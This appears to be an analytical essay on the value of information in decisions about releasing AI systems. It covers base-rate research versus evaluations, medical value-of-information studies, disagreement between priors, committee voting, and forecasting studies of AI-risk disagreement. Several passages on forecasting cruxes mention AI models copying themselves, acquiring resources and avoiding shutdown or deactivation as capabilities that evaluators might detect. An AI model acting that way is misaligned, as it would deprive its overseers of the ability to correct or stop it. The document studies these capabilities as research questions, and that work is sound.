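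The base rate adds nothing to the strong evaluation only if the developer has already paid for the evaluation. If the evaluation would still cost 0.1, a developer who learned that the base rate was 1% would not buy it, because it would save only 0.053. Learning the base rate first is then worth about 0.02, because the developer can avoid paying for an unnecessary evaluation.

### When each is worthless alone

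Two pieces of information can also be complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. Suppose releasing a dangerous system is only 3 times as bad as a needless restriction, rather than 19 times. The danger threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, so a developer with a prior of 7% now releases by default. Learning the base rate alone has no value, because both 1% and 13% are below the threshold. The weak evaluation alone has no value either, because a flag raises the probability only to 15.8%.

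Learning the base rate and running the weak evaluation can together change the decision. If the developer knows that the base rate is 13%, a flag from the weak evaluation raises the probability that the system is dangerous to 27.2%, and restricting it then has the lower expected loss. Per 1,000 systems at that base rate, the evaluation flags 65 dangerous ones and 174 safe ones. Releasing all the flagged systems would lose 65 × 3 = 195, while restricting them would lose 174, which saves 21, or 0.021 per system. There is a 50% chance that the base rate is 13%, so the two together are worth about 0.01 per system.

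That is a small amount, but the strong evaluation shows the same pattern on a larger scale:

| Threshold | Evaluation | Evaluation alone | Base rate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | weak | 0.079 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% | strong | 0.571 | 0.40 | 0.571 |
| 25% | weak | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 25% | strong | 0.075 | 0 | 0.11 |

At the 25% threshold, a developer who did not know the base rate would restrict the system if the strong evaluation flagged it. If the base rate were 1%, that would be a mistake, because a flagged system would have only a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. Base-rate research has no value alone, but it lets the developer ignore such flags, which raises the combined value from 0.075 to 0.11.

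The table of values at different priors shows why. Learning the base rate changes the developer's prior from 7% to either 1% or 13%, so an evaluation afterwards is worth the average of its values at those two priors. At the 5% threshold, the strong evaluation is worth 0.053 at 1% and 0.289 at 13%, an average of 0.171, compared with 0.571 at 7%. Learning the base rate moves the prior away from the threshold, where the evaluation is worth most. At the 25% threshold, the weak evaluation's range runs from 11.8% to 34.8%. The developer's initial prior is outside that range, and learning that the base rate is 13% moves it inside.

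Exact knowledge of the base rate makes the weak evaluation useless, but a small study can make it slightly more useful. For example, examining ten past systems raises the weak evaluation's value from 0.079 to 0.085, averaged over everything the developer might find. If all ten turn out to be safe, the probability falls to 3.6%, which is within the weak evaluation's range at the 5% threshold.

Because of cases like these, we can't classify two sources of information as substitutes or complements without knowing the decision. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, proposed a strict definition under which two signals are substitutes only if each makes the other less valuable in every decision problem. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) objects that most pairs of signals fail that test. Two weather observations, for example, may be substitutes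 for one decision and complements for another. The base rate and the weak evaluation also fail the test, because they are substitutes at a threshold of 5% and complements at 25%.

A threshold can easily be uncertain by that much. De Rooij and colleagues found that calculated thresholds for treating one form of tuberculosis were around 2% to 3%, while most doctors said they would treat a patient only if the probability of disease was at least 20% to 50%. If two people at an AI company differed that much about how bad each kind of error is, they could disagree about whether the base rate is worth studying even if they agreed on every probability.

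A developer should value an evaluation together with whatever else they know or are about to learn. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* applies this to AI systems that advise people. Better performance on a standard benchmark shows that an AI system's advice has become more valuable on its own, but the person being advised cares about the joint value of the advice and their own information.

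### Prevalence and test accuracy in medicine

So far the developer has known how accurate each evaluation is. Medical researchers often don't know how accurate a screening test is, so their value-of-information studies treat the prevalence of the disease and the accuracy of the test as separate unknowns. They then estimate the value of learning each one exactly while the rest stay uncertain, which is called the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines EVPPI for a single unknown or a group of them. The 0.40 for learning the base rate is an EVPPI.

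Maheswaran and Barton (2012), in *Intensive Case Finding and Isoniazid Preventative Therapy in HIV Infected Individuals*, compared nine ways of screening people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa for tuberculosis, using symptoms, chest X-rays, sputum microscopy or some combination. People who screened positive would be treated for tuberculosis, and the rest would receive a preventive drug. Maheswaran and Barton used simulations to estimate costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They then calculated the value of further research, assuming 1.5 million new HIV infections a year and a decision that would stand for five years. The table gives the results in millions of US dollars for two limits on what a health service would pay for one QALY.

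| Unknown | Limit of $2,167 | Limit of $6,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of active and latent tuberculosis | 1.7 | 51.5 |
| Cost of screening | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| Costs and outcomes of tuberculosis treatment | 0.7 | 9.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity of screening | under 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Costs and outcomes of preventive treatment | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Quality of life in each state of health | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everything together | 2.0 | 97.7 |

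At the higher limit, knowing the prevalence was worth almost six times as much as knowing the accuracy of the screening methods. At the lower limit, almost nothing was worth learning, because Maheswaran and Barton were already 96% sure that the cheapest strategy, sputum microscopy for everyone, was the best, compared with only 58% sure at the higher limit.

According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, an EVPPI is larger when the quantity is more uncertain, when it affects the net benefit more strongly, and when the decision is more uncertain. Prevalence met all three conditions. The best estimate for active tuberculosis was 8.6%, with a plausible range of 3.6% to 24.7%. Below 5%, sputum microscopy for everyone was almost certainly the best strategy, and above 10%, other strategies became affordable. The accuracy of sputum microscopy was much less uncertain,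 with a sensitivity between 35% and 45% and a specificity of about 99%. Maheswaran and Barton add that prevalence affects whether research on the other unknowns would be worth its cost.

"Sensitivity and specificity" in the table refers to research on how well the tests work, not to giving one more test to one patient, so this result does not mean that a health service should study prevalence instead of testing patients. A developer can also research how accurate an AI evaluation is. Suppose the developer thinks an available evaluation is equally likely to be as accurate as the strong one or the weak one. At a prior of 7%, learning which it is has no value, because the developer should act on the result in either case. At a prior of 13%, the developer would otherwise ignore the result, because a pass would leave a 5.8% chance of danger. Learning that the evaluation was strong would make a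 pass worth acting on, so finding out is worth 0.14. Research on an evaluation's accuracy is therefore most useful when doubts about its accuracy stop the developer from relying on it.

The tuberculosis figures also show how much the values of different pieces of research can overlap. At the lower limit, the separate values add up to about $4 million, twice the value of learning everything. At the higher limit, they add up to $82 million, less than the $97.7 million from learning everything, so part of the value comes only from learning several things together. The two cases have the same unknowns and differ only in the price of a QALY.

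Those sums may not be exact. Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007), in *Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information in Cost-Effectiveness Models*, explain that the calculation requires one simulation inside another, because the analyst must find the best action for each value of the unknown before averaging. They found that simpler shortcuts can be substantially inaccurate if the unknowns are even slightly correlated or affect the outcome nonlinearly. Maheswaran and Barton used a shortcut to save computing time, after checking for correlation and fitting linear regressions. Errors of this kind probably wouldn't reverse a sixfold difference between prevalence and accuracy, but they could more easily reverse the comparison of the sums.

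A poorly known prevalence is not always worth studying. In *Cost-effectiveness of a new autoantibody test added to Computed Tomography*, Sutton, Sagoo and colleagues (2020) studied a blood test for patients with lung nodules that might be cancerous. Their prevalence estimate of 9.5% came from just seven cancers among 74 patients, and they used two estimates of the test's accuracy, but they found no value in further research. Adding the test to routine scans cost less than £2,500 per QALY, far below their £20,000 limit, and realistic changes in the inputs did not alter the conclusion. The result deserves some caution because some of the authors worked for Oncimmune, which makes the test. But the same reasoning applies to a developer whose plausible base rates are all on one side of the threshold.

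A single study can also improve several estimates. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) consider how many patients to include in a new study of a model that predicts which patients are at high risk. The model's net benefit depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and the same patients provide data on all three. Other designs take the prevalence as known, and *Value of information methods for assessing a new diagnostic test* (2014) covers both kinds. An AI developer could similarly run one evaluation on many past systems that are now known to have been dangerous or safe. The share of dangerous systems would give the base rate, and the evaluation's errors would show how accurate it was.

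### Which comparison to make first

Before building an evaluation, developers should specify which decisions depend on it, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends. Otherwise, even frequent and accurate findings may achieve little. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose evaluations of its AI agents produced findings every fortnight for five months, while the firm changed the software in use only three times. The paper concludes that the firm probably lacked capacity to make repairs more than it lacked information, though it allows that bundling many changes into each update would produce the same pattern. If a firm already has findings it has not acted on, more research on the base rate or the system will not help much.

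When information could change the decision, the developer should first compare the plausible base rates with the range of base rates at which the best affordable evaluation could change it. Finding that range requires only the two error costs and the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity. The comparison often settles the question, so the developer doesn't have to calculate the value of either kind of information.

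If all the plausible base rates are inside the range, the developer should do the evaluation first, because learning the base rate would not change the response to a flag or a pass. If some are below the range and the rest are above it, base-rate research should come first. The evaluation may become useful later if that research leaves the probability inside the range, as ten safe cases would. If all are below the range, or all are above it, neither is worth doing and the developer should act now.

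In the remaining case, some plausible base rates are inside the range and others are outside. The developer has to calculate the value of running the evaluation, of learning the base rate, and of doing both, and subtract the cost of each option. It often makes sense to start with whichever is cheaper, since its result may make the other unnecessary. But a developer should not reject either one just because it is worthless alone.

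## What changes when the people deciding hold different priors?

In the running example, one developer thought the base rate was equally likely to be 1% or 13%, and learning which was true was worth 0.40. Suppose instead that there are two people, one certain that the rate is 1% and the other certain that it is 13%. A study of the base rate would be worth nothing to either of them, because each expects it to confirm what they already believe.

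When two people disagree and each is certain of their view, the disagreement alone does not make information valuable to either of them. Narrowing it can be valuable only if someone else is uncertain, such as a third party who does not know whom to believe, or if the two belong to a group that has to make one decision.

### Two confident sides and one undecided person

Disagreements about AI can be much wider than 1% against 13%. For example, a sceptic might have a prior of 0.12% and a pessimist a prior of 20%. These numbers come from forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100, in a study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. They illustrate a wide gap here and are not estimates of the chance that any one system is dangerous. In this example, each person treats their own number as the known base rate, and both accept losses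 of 1 and 19 for the two kinds of error, which gives a threshold of 5%.

The strong evaluation is worthless to both the sceptic and the pessimist, because its result could change the decision only for priors between about 0.65% and 19.1%, and theirs lie outside that range. A flag would raise the sceptic's probability of danger to just under 1%, which is still low enough to release. The pessimist would narrowly decide to restrict even after a pass, which would lower their probability to only 5.3%.

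The evaluation would change the pessimist's beliefs a great deal, since a flag would raise the probability to 67%. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) score forecasting questions by how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief, and call this score the "value of information". That score differs from decision value, which is zero here.

An undecided person who gives each side even odds of being right has a prior of 10.06%, the average of 0.12% and 20%. Releasing would lose 0.1006 × 19 = 1.911 and restricting would lose 0.899, so this person restricts by default.

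With the strong evaluation, the undecided person would restrict after a flag and release after a pass. Restricting safe systems that the evaluation wrongly flags loses 0.8994 × 0.1 = 0.090. Releasing dangerous ones that it passes loses 0.1006 × 0.2 × 19 = 0.382. The total is 0.472, compared with 0.899 without the evaluation, so the evaluation is worth 0.899 − 0.472 = 0.427.

Learning for certain which side is right would be worth slightly more. If the sceptic is right, the undecided person releases and loses 0.0012 × 19 = 0.023. If the pessimist is right, they restrict and lose 0.80. The average loss is 0.411, so settling the dispute is worth 0.488.

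Few studies settle a dispute for certain. Suppose that a study names the right side with probability r, whichever side that is. The undecided person already restricts, so only a finding in the sceptic's favour can change anything. Such a finding is correct with probability r/2, and releasing then loses 0.023 instead of 0.999, a saving of 0.976. It is wrong with probability (1 − r)/2, and releasing then loses 3.8 instead of 0.8, an extra loss of 3. So:

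value of the study = (r/2) × 0.976 − ((1 − r)/2) × 3 = 1.988r − 1.5

When this is negative, the undecided person does better to ignore the study, and its value is zero. The study therefore has value only if it is right more than about 75% of the time. At 90% its value is 0.289, about two-thirds that of the evaluation, and it matches the evaluation only at about 97%. It needs to be this accurate because wrongly trusting the sceptic loses three times as much as rightly trusting the sceptic saves.

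Even odds are only one way to be undecided:

| Chance that the pessimist is right | Prior | Strong evaluation | Settling the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.223 | 0.300 |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.661 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 10.1% | 0.427 | 0.488 |
| 75% | 15.0% | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| 90% | 18.0% | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of information are worth most to someone who gives the pessimist about a one-in-four chance of being right, because that puts their prior at the threshold. In every row between the two extremes, settling the dispute is worth more than the evaluation. Someone who knows which side is right will act as that side would, whatever the evaluation's result, so they no longer need the evaluation.

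Base rates this far apart are easy to distinguish with 97% accuracy if there are cases to count. Suppose that investigators could examine 16 past systems without error. The chance that all 16 were safe would be 98% if the rate were 0.12%, and 3% if it were 20%. The undecided person would release after 16 safe cases and restrict otherwise, which makes the count worth 0.436, slightly more than the strong evaluation. Finding 16 comparable systems whose state is known is the hard part. For an event such as the existential catastrophe in the original forecasts, there are no past cases to count, so a study has to rely on indirect evidence or argument.

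### Persuading the other side

A person who sees no value in an evaluation for their own decision may still want someone else to see the result. Suppose the sceptic is a developer who needs approval from the pessimist, a regulator. By the developer's probabilities, a restriction loses 0.999 and a release loses 0.023, so approval is worth 0.976.

Lindley and Singpurwalla, in *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, analyse a case in which a manufacturer and a consumer disagree about some quantity, such as the quality of a batch of goods, and the consumer has to choose between two actions. The manufacturer offers to run a type of experiment that both accept, in the hope of changing the consumer's mind, and has to decide how much experimentation to do.

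The developer can choose how many strong evaluations to offer the regulator. Offering one is useless, because a pass would leave the regulator's probability at 5.3%, which is too high for approval. Two passes would lower it to 1.2%, which is enough. If the evaluations make independent errors, the developer assigns a probability of about 81% to two passes, and offering two evaluations is worth 0.808. Offering three is worth less, 0.728, because one flag would leave the regulator's probability at 9%, so approval requires three passes. With four, the regulator would approve despite one flag, and the value rises to 0.946. If each evaluation costs 0.1, the developer should offer two.

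The value of a second evaluation depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. If it would repeat the same mistakes, it adds little, and the regulator should not treat it as fresh evidence.

Each side can expect an evaluation to help its case. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves this for two people who disagree about which of two states is true but agree about how accurate the evidence is. Each expects the evidence to move the other's probability, on average, towards their own prior, and expects more informative evidence to move it further. The sceptic thinks a pass is very likely, and so expects one strong evaluation to lower the pessimist's probability from 20% to an average of 11.5%. The pessimist expects the same evaluation to raise the sceptic's probability from 0.12% to an average of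 0.25%.

The pessimist and the sceptic therefore both expect their disagreement to shrink, though Kartik and colleagues note that a particular result can widen it. A flag would move the pessimist to 67% and the sceptic to 1%, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 66.

People whose beliefs have moved closer together may still disagree about what to do. For both the pessimist and the sceptic to restrict after a flag and release after a pass, a flag would have to multiply the odds by at least 44 and a pass by 0.21 or less. The ratio between those two numbers is about 208, the same as the ratio of the pessimist's prior odds to the sceptic's. The strong evaluation's ratio is 36, which is too low to meet both conditions.

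### Information for a group

In many organisations, a board or committee makes the decision, and it may vote first on whether to gather information and then on what to do. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) compares each member's willingness to pay for information with their willingness to vote for it. The first is the most they would give for the information if they decided alone. The second is the largest individual cost they would accept for the group to have it.

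In their example, Jane, Anne and Bob choose by majority between the status quo, which pays everyone 0, and a change. The change pays Jane −1 in a low state and 6 in a high state, and the two states are equally likely. On her own, Jane would choose the change, with an expected payoff of 2.5. Learning the state first would let her avoid the loss of 1 half the time, so her willingness to pay is 0.5. Her willingness to vote depends on the other two:

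| Payoffs from change (low, high) | Group's choice without information | Group's choice with information | Jane's willingness to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne (−1, 6), Bob (−1, 6) | change | status quo if low, change if high | 0.5 |
| Anne (1, 7), Bob (2, −4) | change | change in both states | 0 |
| Anne (−4, 2), Bob (2, −4) | status quo | status quo if low, change if high | 3 |

When the others share Jane's payoffs, she votes as she would decide alone. In the second scenario, the information is worth nothing to her because she could use it only in the low state, where Anne and Bob would outvote her. In the third, the group would keep the status quo if it learned nothing, and Jane would get 0. With the information, the group chooses what Jane wants in both states, and she gets 6 half the time.

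The general result is:

willingness to vote − willingness to pay = expected cost of being overruled without the information − expected cost of being overruled with it

The gap therefore rises with disagreement before the information arrives and falls with disagreement afterwards. In the third scenario, Jane loses 2.5 if she is overruled without the information, and adding 0.5 gives 3. Figueroa and colleagues prove the result for any voting rule, and for information that comes from a purchase, a pilot project or a delay. The result also helps explain why earlier models found that groups experiment too little. In those models, all members start out alike, so they can disagree only after the evidence arrives.

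An online experiment with 159 students at a Colombian university tested the theory. Each student was in a group with two computer players, which voted for whatever maximised their own expected payoffs. The status quo paid 10 tokens, and the payoff from a change depended on a hidden signal. In the first round, the computer players had the same payoffs as the student, so the student was in effect deciding alone, and the researchers recorded the highest price the student would pay to reveal the signal. In three later rounds, the computer players could have different payoffs from the student, who chose whether to buy the information for the group at that same price.

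For 80 of the students, the better option depended on the signal. These students were 42 percentage points more likely to buy the information when they faced disagreement without it, and 16 to 20 points less likely to buy it when they faced disagreement after one of the two signals. Both effects are consistent with the theory. For the other 79 students, one option was better whatever the signal, and the results were inconclusive.

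That second group resembles the sceptic and the pessimist, who would each act the same way after a flag as after a pass. In theory, such people should still care about information that changes other members' votes. The experiment gives little reason to think they would realise this, although students who had served on councils or similar bodies came somewhat closer to the prediction.

### A divided release committee

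The members in this model differ in what they stand to gain, but the same subtraction works for people who differ in their priors, like those in the release example, if each member uses their own probabilities and learns nothing from how the others vote. If the sceptic, the undecided person and the pessimist sit on a committee that decides by majority, the undecided member has the deciding vote both before and after the evaluation, because a result multiplies everyone's odds by the same number and so keeps the members in the same order. The committee therefore restricts by default and would release after a pass.

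| Member | Strong evaluation, deciding alone | Strong evaluation, for the committee | Base-rate study, 90% accurate | Base rate settled for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0 | 0.894 | 0.878 | 0.976 |
| Undecided | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.289 | 0.488 |
| Pessimist | 0 | −0.04 | −0.30 | 0 |

The last three columns show what each kind of information is worth to a member when the committee acts on it. The sceptic would have no use for the evaluation when deciding alone, but on the committee values it more than any other member does, because it will probably produce a pass and change the undecided member's vote. The pessimist would vote against the evaluation even if it were free, because the committee already does what the pessimist wants, and a pass would lead it to release a system that the pessimist would still restrict. Good's theorem covers only people who control what happens after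 they learn the information, so it does not rule this out.

The pessimist objects much more strongly to the 90% study. The pessimist sees a 10% chance that the study will wrongly favour the sceptic, which would lead the committee to release every system, including the ones an evaluation would have flagged. People may therefore object more to a proposal to research the base rate than to a proposal to test the system, even if they expect the research to prove them right.

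The value of learning also depends on the voting rule. If release required a unanimous vote, the pessimist could block it and would vote to restrict after either result, so one strong evaluation would be worth nothing to any of the three. Settling the base rate would still be worth 0.488 to the undecided member if the pessimist accepted the answer. Someone who assigns zero probability to the other side's figure will not accept it, whatever the evidence.

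If the evaluation revealed the system's state exactly, the three members would no longer disagree after seeing the result. They would all restrict a system they knew was dangerous and release one they knew was safe, so they would all vote for such an evaluation, and even the pessimist would value it at 0.80. Figueroa and colleagues make a similar argument about juries. Jurors may differ about how much doubt should lead to an acquittal, but if the evidence is clear enough to unite them, they have more reason to seek it than a single judge does.

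A group may refuse information that would leave its members divided. Ginzburg and Guerra (2017), in *When Collective Ignorance is Bliss*, show that a committee can vote against learning the truth even when the information is free, and confirm this in a laboratory experiment. They conclude that divided societies tend to seek less information. By the reasoning above, that depends on whether people expect to remain divided after learning it.

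Such a refusal can leave everyone worse off than necessary. In one of Figueroa and colleagues' examples, three committee members in Rome consider an archaeological study before deciding whether to extend the subway. Without the study, two of them oppose the extension. With it, a majority would favour the extension whatever the study found, though the members of that majority would depend on the finding. The two opponents therefore vote against the study, even if everyone would receive a small payment for carrying it out. All three would be better off if they carried out the study, took the payment and didn't build, but they have no way to make a promise not to build binding.

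This cannot happen if all the members know one another's preferences, share the cost equally, and stay in the same order from most to least favourable whatever they learn. Under majority rule, the group then gathers as much information as its middle member would gather alone. The release committee meets these conditions as long as its members agree on the error costs and the evaluation's accuracy. If they disagree about the accuracy, a result can change their order.

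### Who should gather the evidence?

Committees often rely on someone else to investigate, and that person has a prior too. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision-maker who depends on an adviser for evidence. The two want the same outcome but start from different estimates of an unknown quantity. The adviser chooses how much of their own effort to spend looking for evidence, and can then disclose or withhold what they find but cannot falsify it.

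An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker searches harder for evidence, for two reasons. The first is that evidence can persuade the decision-maker. Suppose the adviser's best estimate is 2, the decision-maker's is 0, and the loss is the square of the error. Without evidence, the decision-maker will choose 0, which the adviser expects to be 2 too low. If the evidence deserves as much weight as the prior, each will move halfway towards it, leaving them 1 apart. The adviser's loss from the disagreement falls from 4 to 1, a gain that an adviser who already agreed would not have.

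Che and Kartik call the second reason avoiding prejudice. An adviser with a different opinion has a motive to hide unwelcome evidence, so the decision-maker takes silence as a sign that the adviser may be hiding some and moves further from the adviser's view. The adviser can prevent this by finding evidence worth disclosing.

The drawback of an adviser with a different prior is that they disclose less of what they find. If all advisers worked equally hard, one who shared the decision-maker's prior would be best. But when advisers choose how hard to work, Che and Kartik show that one with at least a slightly different prior is better, because the benefit of the extra effort outweighs the loss from reduced disclosure when the difference is small. They also find that letting the adviser make the decision weakens the incentive to investigate, since the adviser no longer has anyone to persuade.

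Che and Kartik's model allows a continuous range of decisions, while a release decision has two options. The earlier work they cite on two-option decisions has mixed results. In one model, a moderate adviser values information more than a biased one. In another, the best juror is often someone strongly biased against what the decision-maker would do by default, because new information can only improve that juror's position.

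The release example resembles the second model. If the decision-maker is undecided and restricts by default, a sceptical evaluator values running the strong evaluation at 0.894, compared with 0.427 for an evaluator who shares the decision-maker's prior. A pessimistic evaluator would rather not run it. The sceptic also gains nothing by hiding a flag, since the decision-maker would restrict anyway. If the decision-maker's prior were 3%, the default would be to release, and the pessimist would value the evaluation most, at 2.96. Withholding becomes a problem when an evaluator can run several tests and report only the favourable ones, so a decision-maker who appoints someone with a different prior should ask for a list of the planned tests before testing begins.

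## How far has forecasting research narrowed disagreement about AI risk?

The sceptic's 0.12% and the pessimist's 20% are the median probabilities that two real groups gave to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The groups spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. The study is useful to a developer because few others have measured how much argument and evidence change people's beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

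### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with exceptional forecasting records) forecast threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

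Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly, so the institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. Participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

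By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. This closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but little of that was due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like base-rate research, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

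Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The groups also agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They gave chances of 30% and 40%, respectively, to a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

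The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen in between. The median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Disagreement about how hard it would be to kill everyone explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the median forecast was still 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics.

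Opponents in other fields often fail to converge too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Participants in the AI study also had a harder task than most, since they could not run an experiment to settle their disagreements about the year 2100. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, the 20-point gap does not measure how divided AI experts are in general.

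### Measuring what would change a mind

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 37 questions, most of them in about ten minutes each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if it didn't.

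The institute scores each question with a measure that it calls "value of information". Write U for the catastrophe and c for the event in the question. Then:

value of information = P(c) × KL(P(U if c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U if not c), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

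The logarithms are to base 10. Forecasters often receive a score equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and KL(q, p) is the average improvement in that score from forecasting q instead of p when q is correct. The value of information is therefore the improvement in score a forecaster expects from learning the answer.

In one of the institute's examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. The question of whether AI will show this ability scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score the maximum, 0.217, so the question scores about 2% of the maximum. The institute uses this percentage to compare people whose starting forecasts are very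 different.

By this measure, mostly different questions would change the two groups' minds. The top question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, which scored 1.15% of the maximum. The top question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. It scored 2.43% for the concerned group and zero for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared. Neither group put much trust in the other's experts.

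Six questions scored zero for the median member of each group, including whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment and whether American economic growth would average 4%. If each person could instead learn the answer to their own highest-scoring question, the median score would be 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because each person's highest score out of 37 rough estimates is likely to be an overestimate.

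Scores are low partly because people's expected future probability must equal their present one. If they expected to be persuaded, they would already have changed their forecast. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%.

### The question that would narrow the gap most

A question can change two people's minds without bringing them closer together, so the institute has another measure, "value of discrimination". It defines the disagreement between people with probabilities a and b as KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). Then:

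value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement once the answer is known

To calculate the expected disagreement, the institute needs one probability for the event, which it gets by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The answer should narrow the disagreement if the result is positive and widen it if the result is negative.

One of the strongest questions for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The researchers asked it in ten-minute and one-hour versions. One of these versions was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other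 question was best for more than seven pairs.

The pair with the median score consisted of a sceptic and a concerned participant to whom the researchers gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
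| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance that evaluators would find the capabilities is 22.2%. On the Forecasting Research Institute's logarithmic scale, the pair's disagreement is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 if evaluators found the capabilities and fall to 0.401 if they did not. Weighted by that chance, the average is 0.466, so learning the answer should remove about 5% of the disagreement. The institute describes this as 1.2 points out of 22.7, applying the percentage from the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

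Even that small reduction depends on whose probabilities are used. The gap should shrink by 1.8 points using Blake's 15%, but not at all using Yael's 31.5%, because Yael expects her own possible rises and falls to cancel out and Blake to hardly move. Almost all of the expected convergence comes from Blake's confidence that evaluators will find nothing and that Yael will then become less worried.

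The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake. One finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk and wanted real demonstrations. For them, evidence about particular systems is also the best evidence about the prior. Evaluating one system can therefore also help to show how common dangerous capabilities are among similar systems.

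Participants disagreed about what it would mean if evaluators found dangerous capabilities in AI models. Some concerned participants would become more worried because dangerous AI would seem closer. Others would become less worried because the finding would show that evaluators could detect such capabilities in time. One sceptic pointed out that the models might only barely have the capabilities, and that the finding would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. Kartik and colleagues proved that each side expects evidence to move the other towards its own view, but their theorem assumes that both sides agree about how accurate the evidence is. When people disagree about whether a result is good or bad news, more evidence may not bring their views closer.

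The question about the five alignment researchers is an extreme case. Riley, a concerned participant whose estimate is 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate is one in a billion, would not change hers either way. Riley sees a 20% chance that the researchers will halve their estimates, and Claire sees a 1% chance. The calculation combines these into about 5%, so it gives nearly all the weight to the case in which Riley becomes more worried. For the median pair, the question would widen disagreement by about 10%.

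### Writing better questions

The low scores might mean the participants had not found the best questions. McCaslin and colleagues tested a more systematic way to write them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that could plausibly happen by an earlier date, such as 2030, and would greatly change that estimate. They repeated this for later dates to build a "conditional tree", a diagram of events that each make the final outcome more or less likely.

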